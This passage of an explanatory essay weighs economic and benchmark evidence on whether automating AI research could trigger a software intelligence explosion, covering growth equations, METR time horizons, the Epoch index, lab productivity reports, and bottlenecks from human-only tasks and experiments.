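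Chollet returned to the subject in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". In his summary, which the blogger Florent Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he says that intelligence depends on its situation and that our environment, not our brain, is currently the bottleneck. He accepted that some systems, such as science, improve themselves, but argued that bottlenecks and diminishing returns keep them from exploding. In an interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he repeats that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

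Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that we face only some of those problems, because the real world has regularities, and that some methods can exploit a wider range of regularities than others. After seeing a coin land heads 150 times and tails 75 times, someone can sensibly put the chance of another head at about two-thirds, and the same rule works for a coin with any other bias. Humans can also handle a wider range of environments than octopuses can, and are able to walk on the Moon although neither species evolved there.

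The theorem is therefore no obstacle to machines far more capable than people. Chollet's point about the environment is stronger, because many abilities come from culture and experience. MIRI cites AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample, since the program became far better at Go than any person after three days of playing against itself, without learning from human games. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can get all the experience it needs from self-play, which can't teach a chemist how a new compound behaves.

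### When effort outgrows difficulty

Thorstad warns that even slightly diminishing research productivity becomes a large obstacle over many rounds of self-improvement. If β is 0.2 in Jones's equation, the next percentage gain is about four times as hard once technology is a thousand times better. But if research effort has also grown a thousandfold, and λ is 1, growth is still about 250 times as fast as at the start.

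Bloom and colleagues' final estimate of β for the American economy is 3.1 (their 2017 version gave 3.4). At that value, the same improvement makes further progress about 2 billion times as hard, so a thousandfold increase in effort hardly matters. Returns diminish in both cases, and whether progress explodes or nearly stagnates depends only on how strongly they diminish relative to the growth of effort. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth can accelerate even with strongly diminishing returns, as long as the extra output pays for enough additional machines.

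This reply assumes that a system a thousand times better supplies a thousand times as much research effort. Thorstad's straight lines are a reason to doubt that, unless the lines are straight only because of the scale they are plotted on.

### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

Walsh notes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Ord points out that chess ratings are already logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many game points, and each further 400 rating points multiplies that ratio by ten.

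Changing the scale used to measure improvement doesn't remove all the evidence for diminishing returns. Small errors in a weather forecast grow exponentially, so each extra day of useful warning requires a large increase in accuracy. That increase gives a farmer one more day to prepare for a storm, whatever scale the meteorologist uses.

Thorstad asked his opponents for a plausible metric that showed consistent exponential improvement, and said that nobody had supplied one. The research organisation METR published such a metric in 2025. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and tests AI systems on the same tasks. A system's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts.

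The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a very different picture of the same period. Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, by jointly estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare models that took different tests. The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so a score of 150 isn't 20% better than 125.

| Model | Date | Epoch index | METR's 50% time horizon |
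|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | – | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

The index values come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra*. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives the horizons for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Anthropic (June 2026) gives the later ones.

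According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If that pace has continued, the score has risen by some 20 to 25 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, which is a straight line against the logarithm of computing power. Better algorithms account for part of the gain, so extra computing power alone would add fewer points. The line was also less steep before April 2024, when the index rose only about half as fast.

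METR (January 2026) found that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are nearer four months, including the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for METR's stricter 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

These results are consistent, though they look contradictory. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points and the time horizon grew 61-fold, which is nearly six doublings, or about four points per doubling. At 14 or 15 points a year, the horizon would double about every three and a half months. METR calculates its horizons by fitting success rates to the logarithm of task length, so the horizon is roughly the exponential of a score like Epoch's. Much the same test results can therefore support a sceptic's case for linear progress or an enthusiast's case for exponential progress.

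Both measures have faults. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 cut the values for some recent models by up to 20%. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that are easy to score, unlike many problems at work. At four points per doubling, GPT-6 Astra would have a horizon of about 64 hours, but METR's tasks are too short to check this.

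Errors in the benchmarks carry over into Epoch's index. In *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026), Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42% of the problems in its own collection of difficult mathematics questions. Once the best models answer nearly every question on a benchmark, their scores are too close to distinguish them. Developers may also train their models to score highly on well-known tests.

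### Which scale matters for research

Rescaling a measure of ability can turn exponential growth into a straight line, or the reverse, so the shape of the curve can neither prove nor rule out an intelligence explosion. The growth equation depends on how much research effort a more capable system supplies.

Suppose a system's score starts at 10 and rises by one point each time technology A improves tenfold, with a β of 0.2 and a λ of 1. The first tenfold improvement makes further progress about 1.6 times as hard. If research effort rises in proportion to the score, it grows by only 10%, and A's growth rate falls by about 30%. If effort instead rises in proportion to A, the test results are the same, but effort grows tenfold and A's growth rate becomes 6.3 times as high.

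Research output may not follow either scale. For example, an AI system might work on a project with twenty steps that must all succeed, with no one to correct its mistakes. From each row of the table to the next, the system's odds of success on a single step increase tenfold, so the rows are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

| Odds of success on each step | Chance of completing the project |
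|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1 in a million |
| 10 to 1 | 15% |
| 100 to 1 | 82% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 98% |

The first improvement turns a useless system into one that occasionally succeeds. The next makes it dependable, and the one after that adds little. A reader would expect far too much from the next improvement after extrapolating from the middle of the table, and too little after looking only at the first row. A researcher could make even the weaker systems useful by checking each step, but her time would then limit how many projects got done.

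Longer time horizons could matter more than this example suggests if they let AI systems take on projects they couldn't do before. They could matter less if research depends mainly on choosing good questions, which neither measure tests directly. To find the right scale, a laboratory would have to compare how much progress its researchers make with an older model and with a newer one, keeping the number of people and the computing power the same.

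## When automated research would outrun diminishing returns

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Better software then gets more research out of the same chips. If software that is twice as efficient supplies twice as much research effort, R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate in Jones's equation becomes

(dA/dt)/A = δ · A^(λ−β)

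where δ now also covers the fixed amount of hardware. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or in other words if λ/β is above 1. At exactly 1 progress is exponential, and below 1 it slows as the software improves. Since nobody is adding researchers or chips, acceleration under these conditions would be a software intelligence explosion.

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows two cases in which λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

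| Doubling of software efficiency | β = 0.5 (λ/β = 2) | β = 1.25 (λ/β = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 year | 1 year |
| Second | 0.71 years | 1.19 years |
| Third | 0.5 years | 1.41 years |
| Tenth | 16 days | 4.8 years |
| First ten together | 3.3 years | 24.6 years |

When β is 0.5, the doubling times add up to about 3.4 years, so the equation reaches infinity then. When β is 1.25, software still becomes a thousand times better, but it takes a generation.

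The ratio λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, but not how fast, so an estimate of the ratio alone can't be used to predict the speed. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the ratio is still 2, but the doublings take 6.3 years in total. If λ is 0.1 and β is 0.05, they take 29 years.

Research effort could also jump when AI systems replace human researchers. If the systems supplied ten times as much effort, and λ were 1, the first doubling would take five weeks instead of a year. Ten doublings would then take about two and a half years, even with β at 1.25. A return to research below 1 therefore rules out self-sustaining acceleration but still allows a few years of very fast progress that gradually slows.

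Trammell and Korinek make a rough estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers in the world. That capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. But matching the brain's efficiency is itself a research problem, so the estimate assumes some of the progress it is meant to help predict.

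### Automating research across the economy

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out a similar condition for the whole economy in "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" (2017). (The two Joneses are the economists behind the burden of knowledge and the growth equation.) In the version that Trammell and Korinek present, machines contribute to both production and research. A 1% increase in machines raises output by α% and the speed of research by ξ% (xi). Part of the extra output goes into building more machines, so a 1% improvement in technology eventually leads to 1/(1−α)% more machines. Growth accelerates if

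ξ/(1−α) > β

Machines currently account for about a third of income, which suggests an α of 1/3. Bloom and colleagues found a β of about 3 for the American economy, so ξ would have to be above 2 for growth to accelerate. Doubling the machines used in research would then have to make it more than four times as fast, which is hardly plausible. But if automation raised α to 0.8, a ξ above 0.6 would be enough. Growth could therefore accelerate even if ideas remained as hard to find as they are now and people still did some of the work.

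Automating research alone achieves much less if production still depends on people. The condition is then again λ/β > 1, and the economy-wide estimate is only about 1/3. With a constant population, growth would eventually slow even if machines did all the research. If the population grew by 1% a year, automating research would raise the long-run growth of technology from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

Estimates of λ/β based on human researchers may be too low for AI. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argued in 2024 that researchers' average ability fell as a larger share of people went into research. Without that decline, they estimate, λ/β would have been about 0.6, which is still below 1. An AI developer can run many copies of its best system, so it needn't use less able researchers as it expands. Trammell and Korinek add that one large AI system may share information internally much faster than separate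 people can, which would raise λ, and may consider larger combinations of ideas, which would lower β. Nobody has measured either of these effects.

Other economists doubt that extra researchers matter much. They explain steady growth by supposing that the rate of progress has a maximum, perhaps because researchers must do some experiments in sequence. Adding researchers then moves the economy closer to the maximum without raising it. If they are right, λ is close to zero for a large research workforce and β is zero. Automation then wouldn't produce an explosion unless it also raised the maximum.

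American data can't rule this out. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalysed Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole economy. Research effort and productivity had risen so closely together that 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. The data were consistent with a λ of zero, which would mean that hiring more researchers had no effect on growth. Excluding negative values of λ, Erdil and colleagues put λ/β at about 0.25, close to the original estimate. Anyone who uses that figure therefore needs other grounds for believing that research effort drives growth.

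Competition between companies could also limit investment in research. In an appendix to their work on AI and growth, Aghion and his co-authors describe a model in which an innovation needs two stages of research and AI speeds up only one. Rivals then replace each innovation sooner, which makes the other stage less profitable. Companies invest less in that stage, and growth falls.

### Returns to research on software

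The economy-wide figures may be a poor guide to software, just as they are to computer chips. To estimate the return to software research directly, Erdil and colleagues used the free chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep unusually detailed records. They measured research effort by the number of test runs a day, and efficiency by converting gains in playing strength into equivalent gains in speed, counting about 99 Elo points as a doubling.

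Between 2013 and 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second, as in the ratio test, gives a λ/β of about 2.4. But efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network. A statistical model that allowed for such jumps gave a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and a λ/β of 0.83, about a third of the simpler estimate.

The standard error was 0.15, so the true value could easily be above 1. Even if it isn't, that would make little difference at first. With these values, each doubling would take a program that did all its own research 6% longer than the last. If the first doubling took a year, ten would take about 13 years, compared with ten years under exponential growth.

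Erdil and colleagues also estimated returns in four other areas of software. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best way to use limited resources. In each area they measured effort by how many people published papers. The table's middle column follows from their growth figures.

| Area of software | Time for efficiency to double | Time for number of authors to double | Median λ/β | 90% range |
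|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | about 13 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | about 18 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | about 8 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | about 9.5 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

SAT solvers improved much more slowly than computer vision, but their estimated return to research is more than twice as high because the number of authors working on them grew so slowly. SAT solvers are also the only case where the whole 90% range for that return is above 1.

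These estimates are much less reliable than the one for Stockfish, since each uses a single average rate of progress. Erdil and colleagues had to combine that rate with prior assumptions about which values were plausible. Counting authors also leaves out the computing power used for experiments. If computing power grew faster than the number of authors, research effort did too, and the true return is lower than the estimate in the table.

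Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used similar evidence in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) to argue that a software intelligence explosion is likely once AI systems can do all AI research. They compared the rate of software progress in several areas of AI and computer science with the growth in the number of human researchers. According to Trammell and Korinek, the computing power needed for many AI capabilities had roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers had grown a little more slowly. Eth and Davidson concluded that λ/β is probably above 1, and that the first systems to fully automate AI research might create dramatically better ones within months.

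They expect an initial jump because developers could soon run far more AI researchers than there are leading human ones, and further acceleration because they estimate that the return to research, λ/β, is above 1. The jump doesn't depend on that disputed estimate. But the estimate again uses growth in the number of researchers as a stand-in for growth in all research effort, and when the estimated ratio is close to 1, a small error in either growth rate can reverse the conclusion.

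Anson Ho, a co-author of the 2024 estimates, now considers the evidence too weak to settle the matter. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, accept that earlier estimates give a substantial probability of a return above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. But they think that the data behind them are poor and that the standard equation misrepresents how AI research works. They call for targeted experiments instead of more estimates from the same historical data.

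### When fields improve one another

Software research may also accelerate with help from other fields, even if it couldn't alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises yearly software progress by 0.8%, and the same is true of chips. Neither field can sustain acceleration by itself, because 0.8 is below 1. Now suppose a 1% improvement in either field also raises yearly progress in the other by 0.3%. When both improve by 1%, yearly progress in each rises by 1.1%, and growth accelerates.

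The links needn't be equally strong. If better chips raised software progress by 0.9% and better software raised chip progress by only 0.1%, the result would be the same, because a loop's strength depends on the product of its links. If either link were zero, there would be no loop between the fields.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a network of research sectors and includes an economic loop in which greater output pays for further research. In the paper's model, growth becomes explosive when the two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns.

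A simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress reached a singularity, in the mathematical sense, within six years when software research was fully automated and other sectors were 5% automated. A small amount of automation elsewhere can matter because even a weak link between sectors may complete a feedback loop.

The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, so it doesn't predict a singularity within six years of its publication. It also assumes that trends will continue at speeds far beyond any seen so far. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. That condition is demanding because machines must keep taking over the remaining human tasks before those tasks slow everything else down.

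### Has the threshold been reached?

The rule that λ/β must exceed 1 assumes that doubling the efficiency of software doubles research effort. In practice, better software may produce a more capable AI system, and that system may make researchers somewhat more productive. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure each step with data from AI companies. In their September 2026 paper, self-sustaining acceleration requires

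return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to software efficiency > 1

Each response is an elasticity. The return to research is λ/β, and the old rule is the special case in which the other two terms multiply to 1. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each extra point on the index multiplies capability by the same factor.

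| Term | Value | How they reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 1 | A 2024 estimate has software efficiency tripling each year, and they assume that research effort also triples, based on growth of two to three times a year in staff and about 3.3 times in chips |
| Response of research effort to capability | unknown | Hardly any direct evidence exists |
| Response of capability to software efficiency | 6.5 | AI systems trained with ten times as much computing power score about 15 points higher, and they assume better software has the same effect |

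With these values, the missing term must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with a rough estimate of the actual gain. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey for the system card of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would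 have required about an elevenfold gain over the same 16 points.

Multiplying the three terms gives about 0.56, so a 1% improvement in software efficiency currently leads to a 0.56% increase in research effort. Progress would still accelerate by itself if λ/β were above about 1.8. Of the estimates for particular areas of software, only the one for SAT solvers is that high.

The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. People often misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and AI may speed up a task that isn't holding back the project. In a May 2026 survey by METR, technical workers reported that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Over the same 16 points, that would be a gain of only 2% to 4% per point.

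Even if the fourfold estimate of staff productivity is accurate, total research effort would grow by less, because companies also need computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that attributed about a third of the cost of developing leading AI models to researchers' pay. If staff account for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises the total by about 60%, or 3% per point.

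The return to research is the least certain value in the calculation, and it could change the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of yearly software progress but use only one. This table applies their method to four of those estimates and keeps the assumption that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied λ/β | Productivity gain needed per index point | Result if the actual gain is fourfold | Result if it is twofold |
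|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3 times (the value they use) | 1 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

The result exceeds 1 only when tenfold software progress is combined with a fourfold productivity gain. The tenfold estimate, from Ho (2026), is the highest, but that alone is not a reason to dismiss it. It covers every stage of AI development, whereas the threefold estimate covers only the initial stage of training.

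But research effort has probably been growing faster than threefold too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI systems for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues note that this implies much faster growth in research effort, which would lower λ/β. The effect on total effort depends on the starting share, which must have been 1% or less but can't be determined from OpenAI's figure.

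Their paper also describes how to estimate the missing term from a company's research budget. If the company spends its money efficiently, the share that goes on running AI systems shows how much those systems contribute. Cunningham and colleagues multiply that share by a factor for how far better AI can replace more AI, which is 0.15 to 0.3 based on older data. At 0.3, a company would have to spend just over half its research budget on running AI systems to meet the condition. At 0.15, even the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough. No company publishes this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still well below the shares for staff and experiments.

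Both methods suggest that self-sustaining acceleration hadn't begun by September 2026. It may not be far off, though, because research effort is probably becoming more responsive to gains in capability. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 index points can therefore understate the return on the latest few.

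The six-year simulation is compatible with this estimate because it describes what could happen once AI does all software research, while the 9% figure covers a period when people still did much of it. Basil Halperin co-wrote both papers.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

AI systems could speed up AI research without becoming much more useful elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow ability to improve AI software from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy, and only the narrow ability has to feed back into research for this speedup to occur.

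A system learns most easily when it can check its results quickly. It can measure whether a program runs faster, but finding out whether a business strategy worked may take years. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think an early acceleration would probably be concentrated in fields like programming and mathematics. AI might solve long-standing mathematical problems while progress on less self-contained work remained slow.

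Acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training an AI system involves two processes, each of which takes half of the computing power. If AI researchers make one of them 100 times as efficient but can't improve the other, training becomes only about twice as efficient overall. Some kinds of improvement also soon reach a limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better programming can at most double its speed. If AI could make only some kinds of improvement, the acceleration would therefore end as a "growth spurt", unless AI also learned to make the others.

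But progress in one narrow area could spread to others. A system that searches for better training methods might discover one that lets later systems learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field.

Narrow AI abilities can also speed up progress by bringing in money. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, staff and data. Adding these economic loops to the main calculation could bring the total above 1 even if the software loop stayed at 0.56, but they would have to contribute more than 0.44, and nobody has estimated whether they do.

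Revenue at AI companies has been growing about threefold a year, but investors still provide most of the money they spend. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. So a company can be in a strong financial loop while the wider economy has hardly changed. The economic loops also work more slowly than the software loop because new factories and power stations take years to build.

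### What the laboratories report

AI companies' own figures show AI doing much more of their research. Claude writes most of Anthropic's merged code, and it helped engineers there merge about eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions about the next step in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

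Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. If AI-led work is 26% of the total and staff do as much as before, it raises output by about 35%. AI also helps staff with the rest of the work, so the full effect could be larger.

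These figures measure activity more directly than progress. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as many useful discoveries, because an engineer with a coding agent may write longer programs or try ideas that weren't worth the effort before. Results on harder tests are also uneven. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but do poorly at complex debugging.

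The pace of improvement is a better test, and Anthropic's system card of September 2026 found no sustained doubling of it. If research effort had quadrupled, progress would have become about four times as fast with λ at 1, or twice as fast with λ at 0.5, before harder problems began to slow it down. The absence of a doubling is easier to explain if AI has raised total research effort by something like 60%, as the adjustment for computing costs suggests. The Epoch index is also consistent with this, since it has risen at a steady rate since 2024 while AI took on much more of the work.

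AI could be contributing substantially to research even if the pace of progress is steady. Some of its help may be offsetting problems that would otherwise have slowed research, just as rising numbers of engineers kept Moore's law going. Research done in the summer of 2026 may also not have reached a released model by September.

The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he argues that OpenAI's models have made little or no progress on tasks taken from the company's real research, even as their scores on other tests have climbed. These tasks are a useful check because they are closer to the missing term in the calculation than code counts or general test scores are. But a flat score on one company's tasks could mean either that AI isn't getting better at research or that it is improving at parts of research those tasks don't cover.

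Forecasters have taken the possibility of acceleration seriously but have not expected it soon. In a small METR study in August 2025, they estimated the chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines hardware and software gains, would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records of accurate predictions. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. The two forecasts are compatible, because AI systems could do all the work of building their successors and each generation could still take longer to build than the last.

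## What could hold back automated research

For simplicity, the growth equation combines every input to research in one number, R. This implies that enough AI systems can make up for a shortage of people, experiments or anything else. But an input that AI labour can't replace could become a bottleneck and slow progress even if the return to research is above 1.

### Tasks that only people can do

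Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a large number of tasks. AI systems can do a share α (alpha) of them, and people have to do the rest. The tasks depend on one another, so extra work on one only partly makes up for a lack of work on another. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is therefore below 1. (This is the quantity written as ε in the formula for weak links, not the earlier σ for the response of output to technology.)

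Let L be the number of human researchers, which is also what they would produce without AI. However cheap and plentiful AI labour becomes, research output can't rise above

L · (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli's main value for σ is 0.61. At that value, when AI can do half of the tasks, the ceiling on output is about 6 times the human level. Researchers can spend twice as much time on each remaining task, which doubles output, and abundant AI work on the other tasks makes up for part of the remaining shortage, which roughly triples output from there. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is about 370 times the human level.

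A laboratory would need an enormous amount of AI labour to get close to the higher ceiling. This table applies Tadepalli's model to smaller amounts.

| AI labour compared with the human workforce | Output at 50% automation | Output at 90% automation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times the human level | 11 times |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 times | about 210 times |
| Unlimited | 5.9 times | about 370 times |

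Extra copies of an AI system raise output much more when few tasks still require humans. Increasing the AI workforce from ten to a thousand times the size of the human workforce raises output by only about a third when 50% of tasks are automated, but multiplies it 19-fold when 90% are.

These ceilings depend heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for AI research. Tadepalli takes his value from an economic model of automation and considers a range from 0 to 0.83. That range puts the ceiling between 2 and 59 times the human level at 50% automation, and between 10 and about 760,000 times at 90%.

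The main reply is that the ceiling rises as AI takes over more tasks, and some evidence suggests that this is happening quickly. If the 26% of research that Claude led at Anthropic in August 2026 counts as automated, the ceiling there had risen in six months from barely above the human level to about 2.2 times that level. The true ceiling was probably lower, because people still supervised the work.

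### How fast automation has to spread

Earlier models asked what would happen once machines did all AI research. In Tadepalli's model people always keep some tasks, but progress can still accelerate if their share shrinks fast enough. A software intelligence explosion then has two conditions:

- **Efficiency:** each doubling of the total research done so far must more than double the AI labour that a fixed stock of chips can supply. This is the familiar condition that λ/β must exceed 1, applied to the cost of running AI systems.
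- **Capability:** each doubling must also more than double the ceiling set by human-only tasks.

If only the efficiency condition holds, AI labour becomes abundant, but people can't keep up with the tasks AI still can't do. This is an example of Baumol's cost disease. If only the capability condition holds, AI can do more and more kinds of work, but the supply of AI labour grows too slowly to offset the increasing difficulty of research.

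Tadepalli estimates the efficiency return by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency by that of research staff. He estimates that AI systems become about 2.5 times as efficient at a fixed task each year, while staff at leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Tadepalli bases his estimate of the capability return on METR's time horizons, which doubled every 131 days from 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He then uses the time people took on 96 of METR's tasks to estimate how much work lies within each horizon. By his estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He puts the capability return at 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

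Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on noisy historical data. Efficiency gave the lower return in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress, and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

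The capability return looks well above 1, but it depends on an estimate of how much work lies in long tasks, and that estimate relies on only 15 tasks, which took people between four and 18.5 hours. Including every task over one hour lowers the return to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0, so that tasks can't substitute for one another, has a similar effect. If both changes are right, the return is only about 0.5. METR's tasks are also tidier than most research, so AI systems may be further from automating real projects than their time horizons suggest.

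Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the software loop is currently too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. Tadepalli's results are compatible with that estimate because his conditions describe where the loop would lead if automation kept spreading at recent rates.

### What unlimited intelligence would buy

Benjamin Jones, the economist who described the burden of knowledge, asks in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) how much AI could speed up a laboratory with a fixed budget. His model is much like Tadepalli's, but it includes machines such as microscopes and particle accelerators, and a laboratory can spend what it saves on hiring people. In his main examples, a third of the budget initially goes to machines and σ is 0.5. The last three rows below also assume that machines already do half of the tasks.

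| Change | Immediate effect on the speed of progress |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do | 2.25 times as fast |
| Only AI improves this way, and it does half of the machines' tasks | 1.44 times |
| Machines take over every human task but are no more productive than before | 2.25 times |
| Infinitely productive machines take over a quarter of human tasks | 4 times |
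| Infinitely productive machines take over 90% of human tasks | 225 times |

Machines would have to take over just over half of the work people now do to make progress ten times as fast, however intelligent they became. If they took over 80% of it, they would need to be only about ten times as productive as today's machines. Jones therefore expects the range of tasks AI can do to matter more than how well it does a few of them. His figures describe the immediate gain, which would shrink later if further discoveries got harder.

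The evidence for such bottlenecks in research is fairly broad but indirect. In a 2019 study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones examined how the quality of a team's work depended on its members. In every field, the weaker members counted for more than they would in a simple average, and the typical result corresponded to a σ of about 0.5. But the study covered only human teams, and AI systems might fill gaps that a strong colleague can't.

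Jones also points to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It made one step of drug design much faster, but chemists still had to find a compound that worked and test it in cells, animals and people. He expects AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design far more than drug development or particle physics. AI research falls in between because it consists largely of thinking and programming but also needs expensive experiments.

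### Do experiments limit AI research?

An AI system might suggest a better way to train a model in seconds, but testing the idea could occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and final training runs used the rest. AI systems doing research also need chips, so with a fixed stock of hardware, running more of them leaves fewer chips for experiments. Tadepalli's model does not include experiments.

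In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether researchers and computing power can replace each other. They collected figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, and studied how the companies' mix of the two changed with relative prices. A mix that hardly responds to prices suggests that a company needs the two in fixed proportions.

Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily computing power and research labor can substitute for each other, and got opposite answers depending on how they measured computing power. When they counted all research computing power, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means the two are good substitutes. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at the size of leading models, it was −0.10, which is effectively zero. The standard errors were 0.34 and 0.18, so random variation is unlikely to explain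 the gap.

A made-up example shows how the same history can give both answers. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper compared with researchers' pay, and a company buys 380 times as much of it per researcher. This gives an elasticity of 2.58. But suppose the largest models also need 380 times as much computing power to train. The company can run only as many full-size experiments per researcher as before, even though each one costs 38 times as much compared with pay. The elasticity is zero because the ratio of experiments to researchers did not change with the price.

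The difference matters for automated research. If researchers and computing power start out equally important and the elasticity is 2.58, ten times as many researchers with the same computing power would produce about 4.6 times as much research. If the elasticity is zero, the extra researchers would add nothing.

How much limited computing power would hold back automated research depends largely on how often researchers need full-size experiments. Better software could ease the bottleneck by letting the same chips train more models of a given ability. More capable AI researchers might also learn more from small tests, choose experiments better, or stop failed ones early. These savings would ease the bottleneck only if companies used them to run more experiments, and not just to train larger models.

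Nobody has shown that these savings would be large enough. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of AI labour and computing power to see how each affects their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would work with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

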